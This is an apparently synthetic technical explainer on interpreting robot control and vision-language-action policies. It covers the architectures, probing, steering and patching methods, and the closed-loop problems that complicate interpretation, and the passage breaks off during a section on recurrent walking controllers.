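# Interpreting continuous-control and vision-language-action robot policies

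## What is a learned robot policy, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. For decades engineers wrote such functions by hand, using equations for the robot's body and its contact with the ground. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network with from a few hundred thousand to many billions of adjustable weights. A training procedure sets these weights by trial and error in simulation or from recorded demonstrations. Such networks now control four-legged and humanoid robots, robot arms and cars. Reading the weights does not explain why a robot stumbled on gravel or reached for the wrong cup. Interpreting a policy means finding out which quantities inside the network shape its behaviour, and checking that account against what the robot does.

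### One control step

*Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026) describes a controller for a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. At each step, the policy receives 42 numbers, along with the velocity at which the robot should travel. Three of the 42 give the body's rotation speed, three give the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the rest are the twelve joint angles, the twelve joint speeds and the policy's twelve outputs from the previous step. Of the 42 numbers, all but the previous outputs are proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own body.

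The network then puts out twelve new numbers, one per joint. Each is an offset from a fixed standing pose, so that pose plus offset gives a target angle $q^*$. A small formula at each motor, the proportional-derivative or PD controller, converts the target into a turning force:

$$\tau = k_p (q^* - q) - k_d \dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot{q}$ its speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains. The formula acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, with a damper that resists fast motion. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that the joint never reaches the target during the motion. Anyone interpreting these outputs should therefore read them as instructions about how hard to push and in which direction, not as a forecast of where the leg will be.

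Next the physics runs. The policy usually works at about 50 steps a second, while the motors update their forces much faster, at around 1,000 a second on real hardware. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained the four-legged robot ANYmal, simulated four physics steps of 5 milliseconds for every step of the policy. At the end of those 20 milliseconds the body has moved, the sensors give new readings, and the cycle starts again. Two equations describe it:

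$$a_t = \pi(o_t, h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ takes the observation $o_t$ and any memory $h_t$ from earlier steps, and returns the action $a_t$. A network with memory also updates $h_t$ at every step. The world, or a simulator, takes the full physical state $s_t$ and the action and returns the next state.

The observation is only part of the state. The friction of the floor belongs to $s_t$ because it affects what happens next, but no sensor measures it. Robotics papers often use "state" for both, as Ha and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference matters when we ask whether a network has inferred something that the robot's sensors do not measure.

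Because $a_t$ alters $s_{t+1}$, which determines $o_{t+1}$, the policy's output affects its next input. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it is the main reason these networks are harder to study than image classifiers. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from a starting position to success, a fall or a time limit.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Most learned walking controllers come from reinforcement learning in simulation. The designers write a reward, a number that the simulator computes at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total over a rollout:

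$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Rudin and colleagues used a weighted sum of nine terms as the reward. The main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded velocity; others penalise large joint forces, abrupt changes of target and collisions of the knees or shins. Neither the reward nor the action format specifies a gait, so the policy learns the order in which the legs move. They also varied the simulated floor's friction from one robot to another and shoved the robots every ten seconds, so that the policy would cope with conditions not specified in advance.

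The simplest policy network is feedforward. It computes $a_t = \pi(o_t)$ and keeps no memory. The controller in *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) is typical, with 53 inputs, three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 16 outputs. Designers often give a feedforward controller some access to the past by feeding it the last several observations together, which is called frame stacking, or by giving it a clock. In *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026), for example, one version of the policy receives a repeating phase signal instead of information about the box it is moving. A rhythm inside a network needs further explanation only if the network has no clock input.

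A recurrent controller has its own memory. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) studies one that passes 36 input signals through two ordinary layers into a long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent network, with 128 cells. Each cell carries two numbers forward, so the memory at any moment is a list of 256 numbers, and a walk traces a path through a 256-dimensional space. The controller outputs twelve joint forces directly, without a PD formula.

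Many walking policies go through a further training stage, which Ha and colleagues call privileged learning. A teacher policy first trains with information available only in simulation, such as exact friction and terrain height. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from a history of ordinary sensor readings. To match a teacher that has the friction value, the student has to infer something equivalent from how its joints have moved. Student networks are therefore a natural place to look for an internal estimate of ground properties.

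### Controllers that learn from demonstrations

Rewards are harder to write for robot arms, so designers more often use imitation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the network on pairs of observations and expert actions $(o_i, a_i)$ to minimise the gap between $\pi(o_i)$ and $a_i$. Its known weakness is that small errors accumulate, because a slightly wrong movement leads to a situation absent from the demonstrations, where the next movement is likely to be worse. One policy trained this way is ACT, a transformer of about 80 million parameters that takes camera images and joint positions. It has no language input, which makes it a useful comparison for models that follow instructions.

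End-to-end driving networks often learn in the same way, from recordings of human drivers. They map camera frames to a steering angle or a short planned path, without separate hand-built modules for finding lanes and other cars. Because their input is an image, much of the work on interpreting them produces pictures showing which pixels mattered.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is also usually an imitation learner, but it starts from a network already trained on a vast quantity of images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a typical VLA with 7 billion parameters and three parts: a vision encoder that turns patches of the camera image into vectors, a small projector that maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model itself, Llama 2. The image patches and the words of the instruction then pass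 through the same transformer layers as one sequence, whose elements are called tokens.

VLAs differ most in how they turn this sequence into movement. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a discrete route, where the language model predicts actions as if they were words, from a continuous route, where a dedicated output head generates real numbers.

OpenVLA represents actions as discrete tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin one of the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model produces the seven action tokens one after another and is trained with the same next-token objective as for text. Action tokens and ordinary words share a vocabulary, so researchers interpreting the model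 can check which of them an internal vector favours. The model produces about six actions a second on a single high-end graphics card, which is too slow for a robot that needs 25 or 50.

Designers adopted action chunks partly for speed. A chunk is a sequence of future actions that the model predicts together and the robot carries out before the model runs again. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a chunk holds 20 actions of 12 numbers each, and the robot executes 20 actions a second, so one prediction covers one second of movement. A walking controller reacts to new sensor readings every 20 milliseconds, whereas a VLA that executes a whole chunk of this length reacts only once a second.

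Predicting a chunk of actions one token at a time takes many passes through the decoder. Eight actions of seven numbers each take 56. One remedy is to compress the chunk, as the variant π0-FAST does. According to *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), it applies a discrete cosine transform, which represents a movement as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and then packs the result into fewer tokens.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) takes a different approach with OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts the whole chunk in one pass. The model receives an empty placeholder token for every number in the chunk, and these tokens can exchange information in both directions. A small network, the regression head, converts the final hidden states at those positions into real numbers. Training minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated numbers.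 With this kind of regression, the model gives a single answer per situation. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, every path between the two has the same expected absolute error, including the one that hits the obstacle.

Flow matching avoids that problem because it models a whole distribution of possible movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, use it to produce chunks of 50 actions. During training they take a demonstrated chunk $A$, draw a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them:

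$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad \frac{dA^{\tau}}{d\tau} = A - \epsilon$$

As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1 the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to the demonstration. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the velocity $A - \epsilon$ from the mixture and the robot's observation. To generate a movement, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps along its own predictions, each of size $\delta = 0.1$:

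$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t)$$

Black and colleagues print the training target with the opposite sign, $\epsilon - A$, but their generation rule runs from noise to action and so needs $A - \epsilon$, the form in *ScaleVLA* (2026). Diffusion heads work similarly. The network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted action, and the model generates the robot's movement by removing that noise over many steps, 50 in the version Kim and colleagues tried.

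π0 does this with a separate set of weights, the action expert, which has 300 million parameters and handles the robot's joint readings and the noisy actions. The vision-language part has about 3 billion parameters. The two communicate through attention, the operation by which one token draws information from others. According to *Pri4R* (2026), action tokens can draw on image and language tokens, but not the reverse. An edit inside the action expert therefore doesn't change the vision-language activations in the same pass, while an edit on the vision-language side can affect the expert.

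Its successor π0.5 adds a planning step in words. Given an instruction such as "clean the table", the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", then generates an action chunk from the subtask and the current observation. According to *π0.5* (2025), the action distribution depends on the subtask and not on the original instruction. π0.5 receives the joint readings as text tokens, whereas π0 gave them to the expert. Models also differ in how the expert connects to the vision-language model. In π0.5, the expert draws on the vision-language tokens at every layer, while in SmolVLA, a model of 450 million parameters, it alternates between drawing on them and exchanging information among its own action tokens (Grant, Zhao and Wang, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026).

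### Tools that read a network

Suppose a researcher records the hidden state of a layer, a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, at every step of many rollouts. These vectors form a cloud of points in $n$ dimensions, which the methods below summarise without changing the network.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the cloud is most spread out. The first component is the unit vector $w$ that maximises the variance of $w \cdot x$; each later component does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. If two or three components account for most of the variance, the researcher can plot the activity as a curve. Neuroscientists use the same method on recordings from animals (reviewed in Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025, *Embodied sensorimotor control*). PCA ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them, but the rest of the network may not rely most on the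 directions with the most variation.

A linear probe asks whether a particular quantity $y$, say the robot's forward speed, is present in $x$. The researcher fits

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$$

on some rollouts and measures the error on others. The fitted $w$ also gives a candidate for the direction in which the network represents $y$.

Saliency maps and attention maps both take the form of a heat map over the input, usually a camera frame. A basic saliency map shows, for each pixel $i$, how much a tiny change in it would change the output:

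$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial o_i}\right|$$

An attention map exists only for networks with attention layers. It shows the weights with which output position $i$ mixes in information from input position $j$,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where the network computes the query vector $q_i$ and the key vectors $k_j$, each of length $d$, from its own activations. A bright patch in an attention map means that a layer copied a lot from that place. Later layers may still discard what it copied.

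A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild $x$ from a few entries of a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Grant and colleagues keep 64 entries active at a time, from dictionaries four or eight times as wide as $x$. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, or feature, that a person can try to name by looking at when it is active. The name is that person's interpretation and could be wrong, since a feature active during grasping may be tracking the position of the object, the closing of the gripper or the time since the start.

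### Tools that change a network

Three further tools alter activations while the policy runs.

Ablation removes something. The crude form sets a whole layer's output to zero. A finer one deletes a single direction $u$ of unit length and leaves the rest alone:

$$x \leftarrow x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

If behaviour changes, the removed part mattered in some way, although the network may fail only because a layer of zeros is so unlike anything in training.

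Activation injection replaces activations with real ones from another run. Grant and colleagues record layer $\ell$ during episode A and then, at every time step $t$ of episode B, overwrite

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

before the remaining layers compute the action. The camera shows scene B while part of the network holds activity from scene A, and the resulting movement indicates which of the two that part of the network controls. Researchers on language models do the same within a single pass and call it activation patching. For robots the replacement has to continue through the whole episode.

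Steering adds a push of chosen strength $\alpha$ along a concept direction $v$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ can be the average activation in fast rollouts minus the average in slow ones, the weights of a probe, or a feature from an SAE. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) use a variant in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. The output of a transformer's feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$, and each $w_i$ tends to make certain words more likely. They pick the vectors whose words relate to a concept such as speed, and set their weights $f_i(x)$ to a constant $\alpha$ for every input.

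### Readable, used, controllable

Results from these tools support claims of different strength, and papers do not always distinguish between them. Claims about the friction of the floor under a walking robot are one example.

Friction is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the hidden state on held-out rollouts. This reveals little about the controller, because feet slide more on a slippery floor, the joint sensors register the sliding, and a probe could recover friction from a layer that only passes sensor values along. A fair test compares the probe with one trained on the raw observations and one trained on the hidden state of the same network with random weights.

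Friction is *used* if the policy's computation of the action depends on it. Showing this requires an intervention, such as deleting the friction direction and comparing the effect with that of deleting a random direction of similar size. A lack of effect is hard to interpret because the network may also hold the information elsewhere.

Friction is *controllable* if changing the internal value changes behaviour in the way the name implies. Moving the value towards "slippery" should make the robot step as it does on ice, and moving it further should strengthen the effect. The robot should also stay on its feet.

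None of these can substitute for another. A quantity can be readable while having no effect on movement at that moment. Neuroscientists call brain activity output-null when it varies without driving the muscles, and Almani and colleagues describe the hypothesis that the motor cortex prepares a movement in such dimensions, which would explain why the limb stays still during preparation. A quantity can also be used but hard to control, if the network always combines it with others and changing it alone produces a combination that never arose in training. Conversely, steering can change behavior without showing that the network uses the quantity. A strong push along almost any direction will disturb a robot, and an arm that slows down after a push towards "slow" may be malfunctioning, so these experiments also need a comparison with random directions.

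Häon and colleagues match internal vectors to words, but they state that a match does not prove a causal link to the robot's behaviour, so they intervene to look for one. Grant and colleagues set a stricter rule. They count an SAE feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect when they inject it and let the robot run. This rule suits robots because a change in one action may disappear at the next sensor reading or grow until the robot drops the cup, and a single pass through the network cannot show which will happen.

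## Why are robot policies harder to interpret than networks that answer once?

A researcher who edits the internals of an image classifier can compare the labels before and after, because the image stays the same. A robot policy runs in a closed loop, so its actions affect its later inputs. Within a step or two of an edit, the policy receives inputs that the unedited robot would not have produced, and the final behaviour mixes the effect of the edit with the policy's response to that effect.

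### Feedback can hide an edit or magnify it

Let $x$ be the position of a robot's hand along a line, and $g$ the position it should hold. At each step the hand moves by a tenth of the command $u$, and the policy pushes back in proportion to the error:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -2\,(x_t - g)$$

The hand starts at $g$, so the command is zero. Now a researcher adds a constant 0.5 to $u$ at every step, as in steering. If the policy did not react, the hand would drift by 0.05 a step and end up 2.5 away after 50 steps. But the policy does react. Writing $e_t$ for the error $x_t - g$,

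$$e_{t+1} = e_t + 0.1\,(-2e_t + 0.5) = 0.8\,e_t + 0.05$$

The error stops changing when $0.2e = 0.05$, which gives $e = 0.25$, the push divided by the gain (0.5/2). The hand gets close to this point after ten steps ($e \approx 0.22$) and then settles there. The displacement is a tenth of what the push would have caused alone. Once the error settles, the policy's own command is −0.5, which cancels the push, so the total command is zero, as it was before the edit. Someone who compared only the total commands late in the two runs would find no difference, although the push is still on.

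A policy with a gain of 4 would settle at 0.125 under the same push. This displacement is smaller because the policy corrects more strongly, so its size doesn't indicate how important the edited component is.

Success rates can similarly hide an effect. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) amplified one feature in π0.5's action expert by 50% while a simulated arm was placing a bowl. The arm lifted the bowl an average of 6.1 cm higher than in unedited runs from the same starting states, but it still completed the task in all 30 trials, so the success rate alone would have shown no effect.

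Magnification needs a system that is unstable without control, such as a robot balancing on its legs. Let $x$ now be the robot's tilt, which grows by a tenth at each step if nothing opposes it:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + 0.1\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{t+1} = (1.1 - 0.1k)\,x_t$$

With $k = 2$, each step multiplies the tilt by 0.9, and the robot rights itself. If an edit weakens the response to $k = 0.5$, the factor becomes 1.05. From a starting tilt of 0.01, the first command is −0.02 in the intact policy and −0.005 in the edited one, a difference of 0.015 that would be easy to miss if typical commands are around 1. After 50 steps, about one second for a walking controller, the tilt has shrunk to 0.00005 under the intact policy and grown to 0.115 under the edited one. Ranking edits by how much they change the next action would put this one near the bottom.

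At $k = 1$, the tilt neither grows nor shrinks. An edit that lowers $k$ from 2 to 1.2 leaves the factor at 0.98, and the robot still recovers, though slowly. A further cut of the same size, to 0.4, raises the factor to 1.06, and the robot falls. The effect of an edit therefore depends on how close the controller already was to instability. Jin and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern when they varied how strongly they suppressed single features in π0.5's action expert. Success rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range of edit strengths. This may be because the controller lost stability, or because strong suppression produces activations unlike any in training. The success curve alone can't distinguish these explanations.

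### Physics makes many quantities move together

Researchers often label a unit with the physical quantity that its activity follows. This label is less informative when the network controls a moving body, because the laws of motion relate the candidate quantities to one another.

Take one hip joint of a robot in a steady trot, and treat its swing as a sine wave with phase $\varphi$. If the angle follows $\sin\varphi$, the speed follows $\cos\varphi$. The foot is on the ground while the hip sweeps backward, so contact is a signal that switches on and off as the speed changes sign. The correlation between a cosine and such a square wave is

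$$r = \frac{2/\pi}{1/\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.90$$

A hidden unit that copied the joint's speed would account for 81% of the variation in foot contact, even if it received no input from the foot. Its correlation with the joint's angle would be zero at the same instant but perfect with a delay of a quarter of a cycle, and analysts commonly allow for some delay between activity and movement. Force is also hard to separate from the other variables, because the motor formula $\tau = k_p(q^* - q) - k_d\dot q$ makes it a weighted sum of the target, the angle and the speed. A probe that can find those three can reconstruct the force whether or not the network uses it.

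Putting speed and contact into one regression only partly helps to separate their effects. Their correlation of 0.90 makes the variance of each fitted weight about five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so which one appears to matter more may change from one batch of rollouts to the next. It's better to collect data in which speed and contact are less correlated. For example, a load on the robot's back raises the forces while the joints follow roughly the same path, and ice lets a foot touch the ground without gripping it.

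Robot arms have the same problem. Jin and colleagues wanted to group moments of a task into events such as grasping and releasing, but the hand's position was not enough to distinguish them because a grasp and a release can happen in nearly the same place. They added the camera image, the state of the gripper and the fraction of the task completed. Their method still selects moments from the path of the hand, so it misses an object slipping if the hand keeps moving as before. When they deleted features selected for one task, performance on other tasks fell almost as much. They think many of these features contribute to movements that the tasks share, and they do not claim to have isolated single variables.

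Speed raises a further difficulty. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) distinguish properties of an instant, such as the hand's height, from properties of a stretch of time, such as speed and acceleration. OpenVLA computes each action from the current observation alone, so they argue that no single pass can compute speed or acceleration, and that a unit correlated with speed does not necessarily give control over it. The argument is right about the arm's current speed, which one still image does not show. It is weaker for the speed the model commands, because an OpenVLA action is a change of position per step, and a large change commands fast movement.

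### A policy produces its own inputs

Two policies rarely meet the same observations, which complicates any comparison between them, or between one policy before and after an edit.

The tilting robot shows how badly such a comparison can mislead. Suppose both versions, $k = 2$ and $k = 0.5$, contain an identical hidden unit that copies the tilt. Averaged over the 50 steps, its recorded activity is about 21 times higher in the second network, because the second robot spends those steps tipping over. A researcher who ranked units by their difference in activity, to find what training or editing had changed, would put this unit near the top even though it is the same in both networks.

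The recorded difference has two parts. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ stand for the observations that policies $A$ and $B$ meet in their own rollouts, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the activity of corresponding units. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_A}[h_A] - \mathbb{E}_{d_B}[h_B] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{d_A}[h_A] - \mathbb{E}_{d_A}[h_B]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{d_A}[h_B] - \mathbb{E}_{d_B}[h_B]\big)$$

The left-hand bracket compares the two networks on the same observations, and the right-hand bracket compares one network on two sets of observations. In the tilting example, the left-hand bracket is zero, so the whole difference comes from the right-hand one.

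To separate differences between two policies from differences in the observations they encounter, a researcher can record observations from policy $A$ and feed them to policy $B$. But $B$ may then receive observations it would never have encountered on its own, and its activations on those mean little. The problem is worse for a recurrent network, because its memory fills with a history that its own actions did not create. Also feeding $B$'s observations to $A$ at least shows whether the result depends on which policy's observations the researcher chose.

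The same problem affects the steering vectors described earlier, which subtract average activity in slow rollouts from average activity in fast ones. In a fast rollout the hand is further along at any given step and the images differ, so the vector includes these differences as well as anything the network represents about speed. Failed rollouts also distort the data. When Jin and colleagues replaced some of OpenVLA's activations with approximations, its commands fell to almost zero in some runs. The arm stopped, so the camera image stopped changing and the policy kept issuing near-zero commands. Such a run continues until the time limit and fills the data with repeated samples of the same moment.

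Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, avoid the problem by not letting the policy control the arm. They compared π0.5 with GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, on 10,000 steps sampled from 378 recorded demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks. Both models received the same images, joint readings and instructions, so a difference in their internal responses cannot come from where each had steered the arm. However, the experiment covers only situations that occurred in the demonstrations, one step at a time. It cannot show whether an effect on the next movement would persist when the policy controls the arm and each movement changes its next input. They name such closed-loop rollouts as future work.

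### Movement has no single correct answer

An experimenter can ask a language model for the capital of France and measure how an edit changes the probability of "Paris". A robot reaching for a cup has no single correct answer to measure, because many slightly different movements would work. Jin and colleagues add that a researcher can't tell from a changed action alone whether the change was noise or meaningful, since the outcome appears only after many further steps.

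Wulff and Cangelosi needed a score, and used the squared error that flow matching minimises in training. In the notation of the π0 equations, it is

$$M = \big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

Wulff and Cangelosi ran each model with the true instruction and again with an altered one, then copied activations from the true run into the altered run, layer by layer, to see how much $M$ changed. This locates the layers where wording affects the movement. But the reference is always the original demonstration, so when they changed "left" to "right", a model that followed the new instruction would have scored worse than one that ignored it. They accept this and claim only that language influences the action, not that the models interpret it correctly.

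Robot policies that generate each movement in several denoising steps are also harder to interpret. Flow-matching models such as π0 take about ten steps and diffusion models as many as 100, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Flow-matching VLAs cache the backbone's result and run only the action expert at each step, according to *Physical AI*. With ten steps, "the activation at layer 5 of the expert" is therefore ten different vectors for each action chunk, and a researcher has to decide which to record or edit.

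That choice matters because denoising is itself a feedback loop. Suppose the demonstrations allow only one movement $A^*$ in some situation. A perfectly trained network then predicts

$$v(A^\tau, \tau) = \frac{A^* - A^\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

which always points at $A^*$ from wherever the mixture currently is. If an experimenter adds a push $c$ to the velocity at the first of ten steps, the remaining nine bring the movement back, and the last one lands exactly on $A^*$. The push leaves no trace. If the experimenter adds $c$ at all ten steps, only the last addition survives, and the movement shifts by $0.1c$. Where the demonstrations pass an obstacle on either side, on the other hand, an early push can decide which side the arm takes, while a late one only bends the path. Real networks are not perfect, but two studies that edited "the same layer" at different denoising steps could disagree for this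 reason alone.

Small errors in activations can also have large consequences. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 16 of OpenVLA with approximations that captured 99.9% of the variance, the robot's task success rate fell from 68% to zero. This could happen if, for example, a hidden state had two directions, one with variance 999 and the other with variance 1, and the action depended only on the second. An approximation that dropped the second direction would keep 99.9% of the variance but lose all the information that determines the action. Continuous output doesn't explain the failure, since OpenVLA emits discrete tokens and π0.5, which produces continuous actions, tolerated the same treatment.

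### Which language-model tools still work

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* treats these difficulties as a mismatch between tools and architecture. Researchers developed the standard methods on text transformers, which have seven convenient properties that the paper lists as cautions A1 to A7. Five of them are a single residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), a single unembedding matrix (which converts that vector into a score for every word), layers that are all alike, one forward pass per output, and a target token that anyone can check. The paper sorts VLAs into seven architecture types and identifies which properties each type lacks, from two to six depending on the design. Its main warning is that the tools fail silently, still returning plausible numbers that no longer have their original meaning.

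Current designs already differ in the five properties. The grouping below, which is different from the paper's list of seven types, combines the four families of action head in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) with discrete diffusion, which *Fast-dVLA* (2026) describes. Discrete diffusion models start with masked action tokens and fill them in over several passes.

| Design | One residual stream | Vocabulary for actions | Layers alike | Passes per output | Target token |
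|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action tokens in sequence (OpenVLA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | One per token, seven per action | Yes, but a neighbouring bin is almost as good |
| Direct regression (OpenVLA-OFT) | Yes | No | Yes | One per chunk | No |
| Flow matching, shared attention (π0.5) | No: 2,048 numbers wide in the backbone, 1,024 in the expert | No | Within each part | About ten through the expert | No |
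| Flow matching, cross-attention (GR00T N1.7) | No | No | No | Several through the action module | No |
| Discrete diffusion (Dream-VLA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several | Yes, but tokens settle at different passes |

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers to see which words they favour. It does not transfer to the action expert of π0.5, which has no vocabulary to project onto. Jin and colleagues extend this to VLAs in general, on the grounds that actions belong to a control space and not to the vocabulary, but that is too strong for OpenVLA, whose action bins are vocabulary entries. Häon and colleagues and Babu and colleagues both choose what to steer by projecting internal vectors onto words. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, gives the mixture of transformer and diffusion parts as one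 reason findings from language models do not carry over directly.

When a policy's layers differ in design, the architecture alone can produce patterns that look like discoveries. GR00T N1.7's action module has 32 layers that alternate between drawing on the backbone and exchanging information among the action tokens, and only every fourth layer draws on the text. Wulff and Cangelosi found that altering the instructions changed the module's activations in spikes four layers apart. This spacing would need explaining in a text transformer, but here it is expected from the architecture.

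Wulff and Cangelosi also measured one of these silent failures. Patching every layer and position in turn is expensive, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \nabla_{a}\, M$$

This approximation to patching assumes that the score changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Its estimates agreed closely with real patching on GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.946), but on π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For altered direction words such as "left" and "right", the approximation gave effects near zero in several π0.5 layers where real patching found clearly negative ones. Excluding the direction words raised the agreement in ranking only to 0.25.

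Both models use flow matching and neither has a target token, so those features cannot explain why the shortcut failed on only one of them. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect the cause is non-linear interactions that build up across layers, and they treat any link to the architecture as a hypothesis. Their paper is inconsistent about where the shortcut is worst on π0.5. It names the early layers in one passage and the later layers, for changes other than direction, in another. Anyone who uses the shortcut on a new VLA has to check a sample of its estimates against real patching.

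### What is easier than in neuroscience

An electrode array in an animal's motor cortex records a small fraction of the cells, and the animal never makes quite the same movement twice. A researcher running OpenVLA can record all 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, about 131,000 per token, at every step without disturbing the model. Some neuroscientists train networks to control simulated animals partly for this reason.

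A simulated run can also restart from the same state with the same random seed, so that the edit is the only difference between two runs. For flow-matching models, the seed has to fix each chunk's starting noise, or the actions will differ even without an edit. Exact repetition is hard in an unstable system because graphics cards can round sums differently from one run to the next, and the instability amplifies those differences. With the factor of 1.05 from the tilting example, a difference of one part in ten million grows 10,000-fold in 189 steps, which is under four seconds of walking. Comparing two unedited runs from the same seed will show whether this is happening.

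The researcher can also cut the feedback loop. In the hand example, replaying the recorded position to the policy shows the edit's effect on the network's output, which is the full push of 0.5 in the command. Letting the hand move shows the edit's effect on the robot, which is the 0.25 that remains after correction.

Physical robots lose some of these advantages because no two runs start identically. Jin and colleagues edited π0.5 on a real arm that had to approach red or yellow chips, and plotted the edited runs against the range of distances the arm reached without edits. The results were noisy in several earlier layers. The clearest effect came from the expert's layer 17, where stronger suppression left the hand further from the chips named in the instruction.

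## How does a recurrent network make a legged robot walk?

The rhythm of a walking controller could come from the network's memory, if that memory oscillates by itself and drives the legs, or from the closed loop, if the position of the legs times the next step. Some researchers build networks to generate gaits. Brown University's *Artificial neural network reproduces gait patterns of four-legged animals* (2026), for example, describes a model of how an animal could produce several distinct gaits. In a robot policy, the gait develops during training, so researchers have to find out afterwards what produces it. A group at the University of Colorado Boulder investigated this in a simulated ANYmal whose controller has the 128-cell LSTM memory described earlier, using methods that neuroscientists apply to the motor cortex of monkeys.

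### A closed orbit in the memory

Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, commanded the trained robot to walk forward at 2 metres a second and recorded the 128 cell values every 20 milliseconds. They aligned the strides at the moment the right front foot left the ground, averaged them, and applied PCA. In the first three components, the cell values traced a near-ellipse once per stride. The twelve joint torques traced a figure eight with sharp bends.

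A closed path is weak evidence by itself. The joint angles repeat with every stride, so the activity of any hidden unit that depends on them will repeat too. The Colorado group later made the same point about an earlier study of a two-legged robot, calling the network's cyclic activity unsurprising because walking is cyclic.

A limit cycle also has to pull the state back after a disturbance. To test this, Rush and colleagues abruptly changed the robot's body velocity for a single time step. The memory left its usual path and returned to it within one to two strides, or roughly 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. They take this to confirm a stable limit cycle, though they tested only one push on one simulated robot. The cycle is a property of the body and the network together. The robot regained its balance over the same period, so a memory that merely followed the sensors would have returned to its path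 too.

### Why a circle is less tangled than a figure eight

The ellipse matters more because of a measure called trajectory tangling, which neuroscientists developed for recordings from monkeys. For a path $x_t$ with velocity $\dot{x}_t$, the tangling at time $t$ is

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\|\dot{x}_t - \dot{x}_{t'}\|^2}{\|x_t - x_{t'}\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The numerator compares the direction and speed of movement at two moments, and the denominator compares the positions. $Q$ is large when the path passes through nearly the same place twice while heading in different directions. The constant $\varepsilon$, a tenth of the path's variance, prevents division by zero.

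The figure eight $x = (\sin t, \sin 2t)$ passes through the origin at $t = 0$ with velocity $(1, 2)$ and again at $t = \pi$ with velocity $(-1, 2)$. The two velocities differ by 2 at the same position, so the ratio is $4/\varepsilon$. The path's variance is 1, which makes $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $Q = 40$. On the circle $(\cos t, \sin t)$, the velocity is the position turned by 90 degrees, so two velocities differ by as much as the two positions do. For points a distance $d$ apart, the ratio is $d^2/(d^2 + 0.1)$, which never reaches 1.

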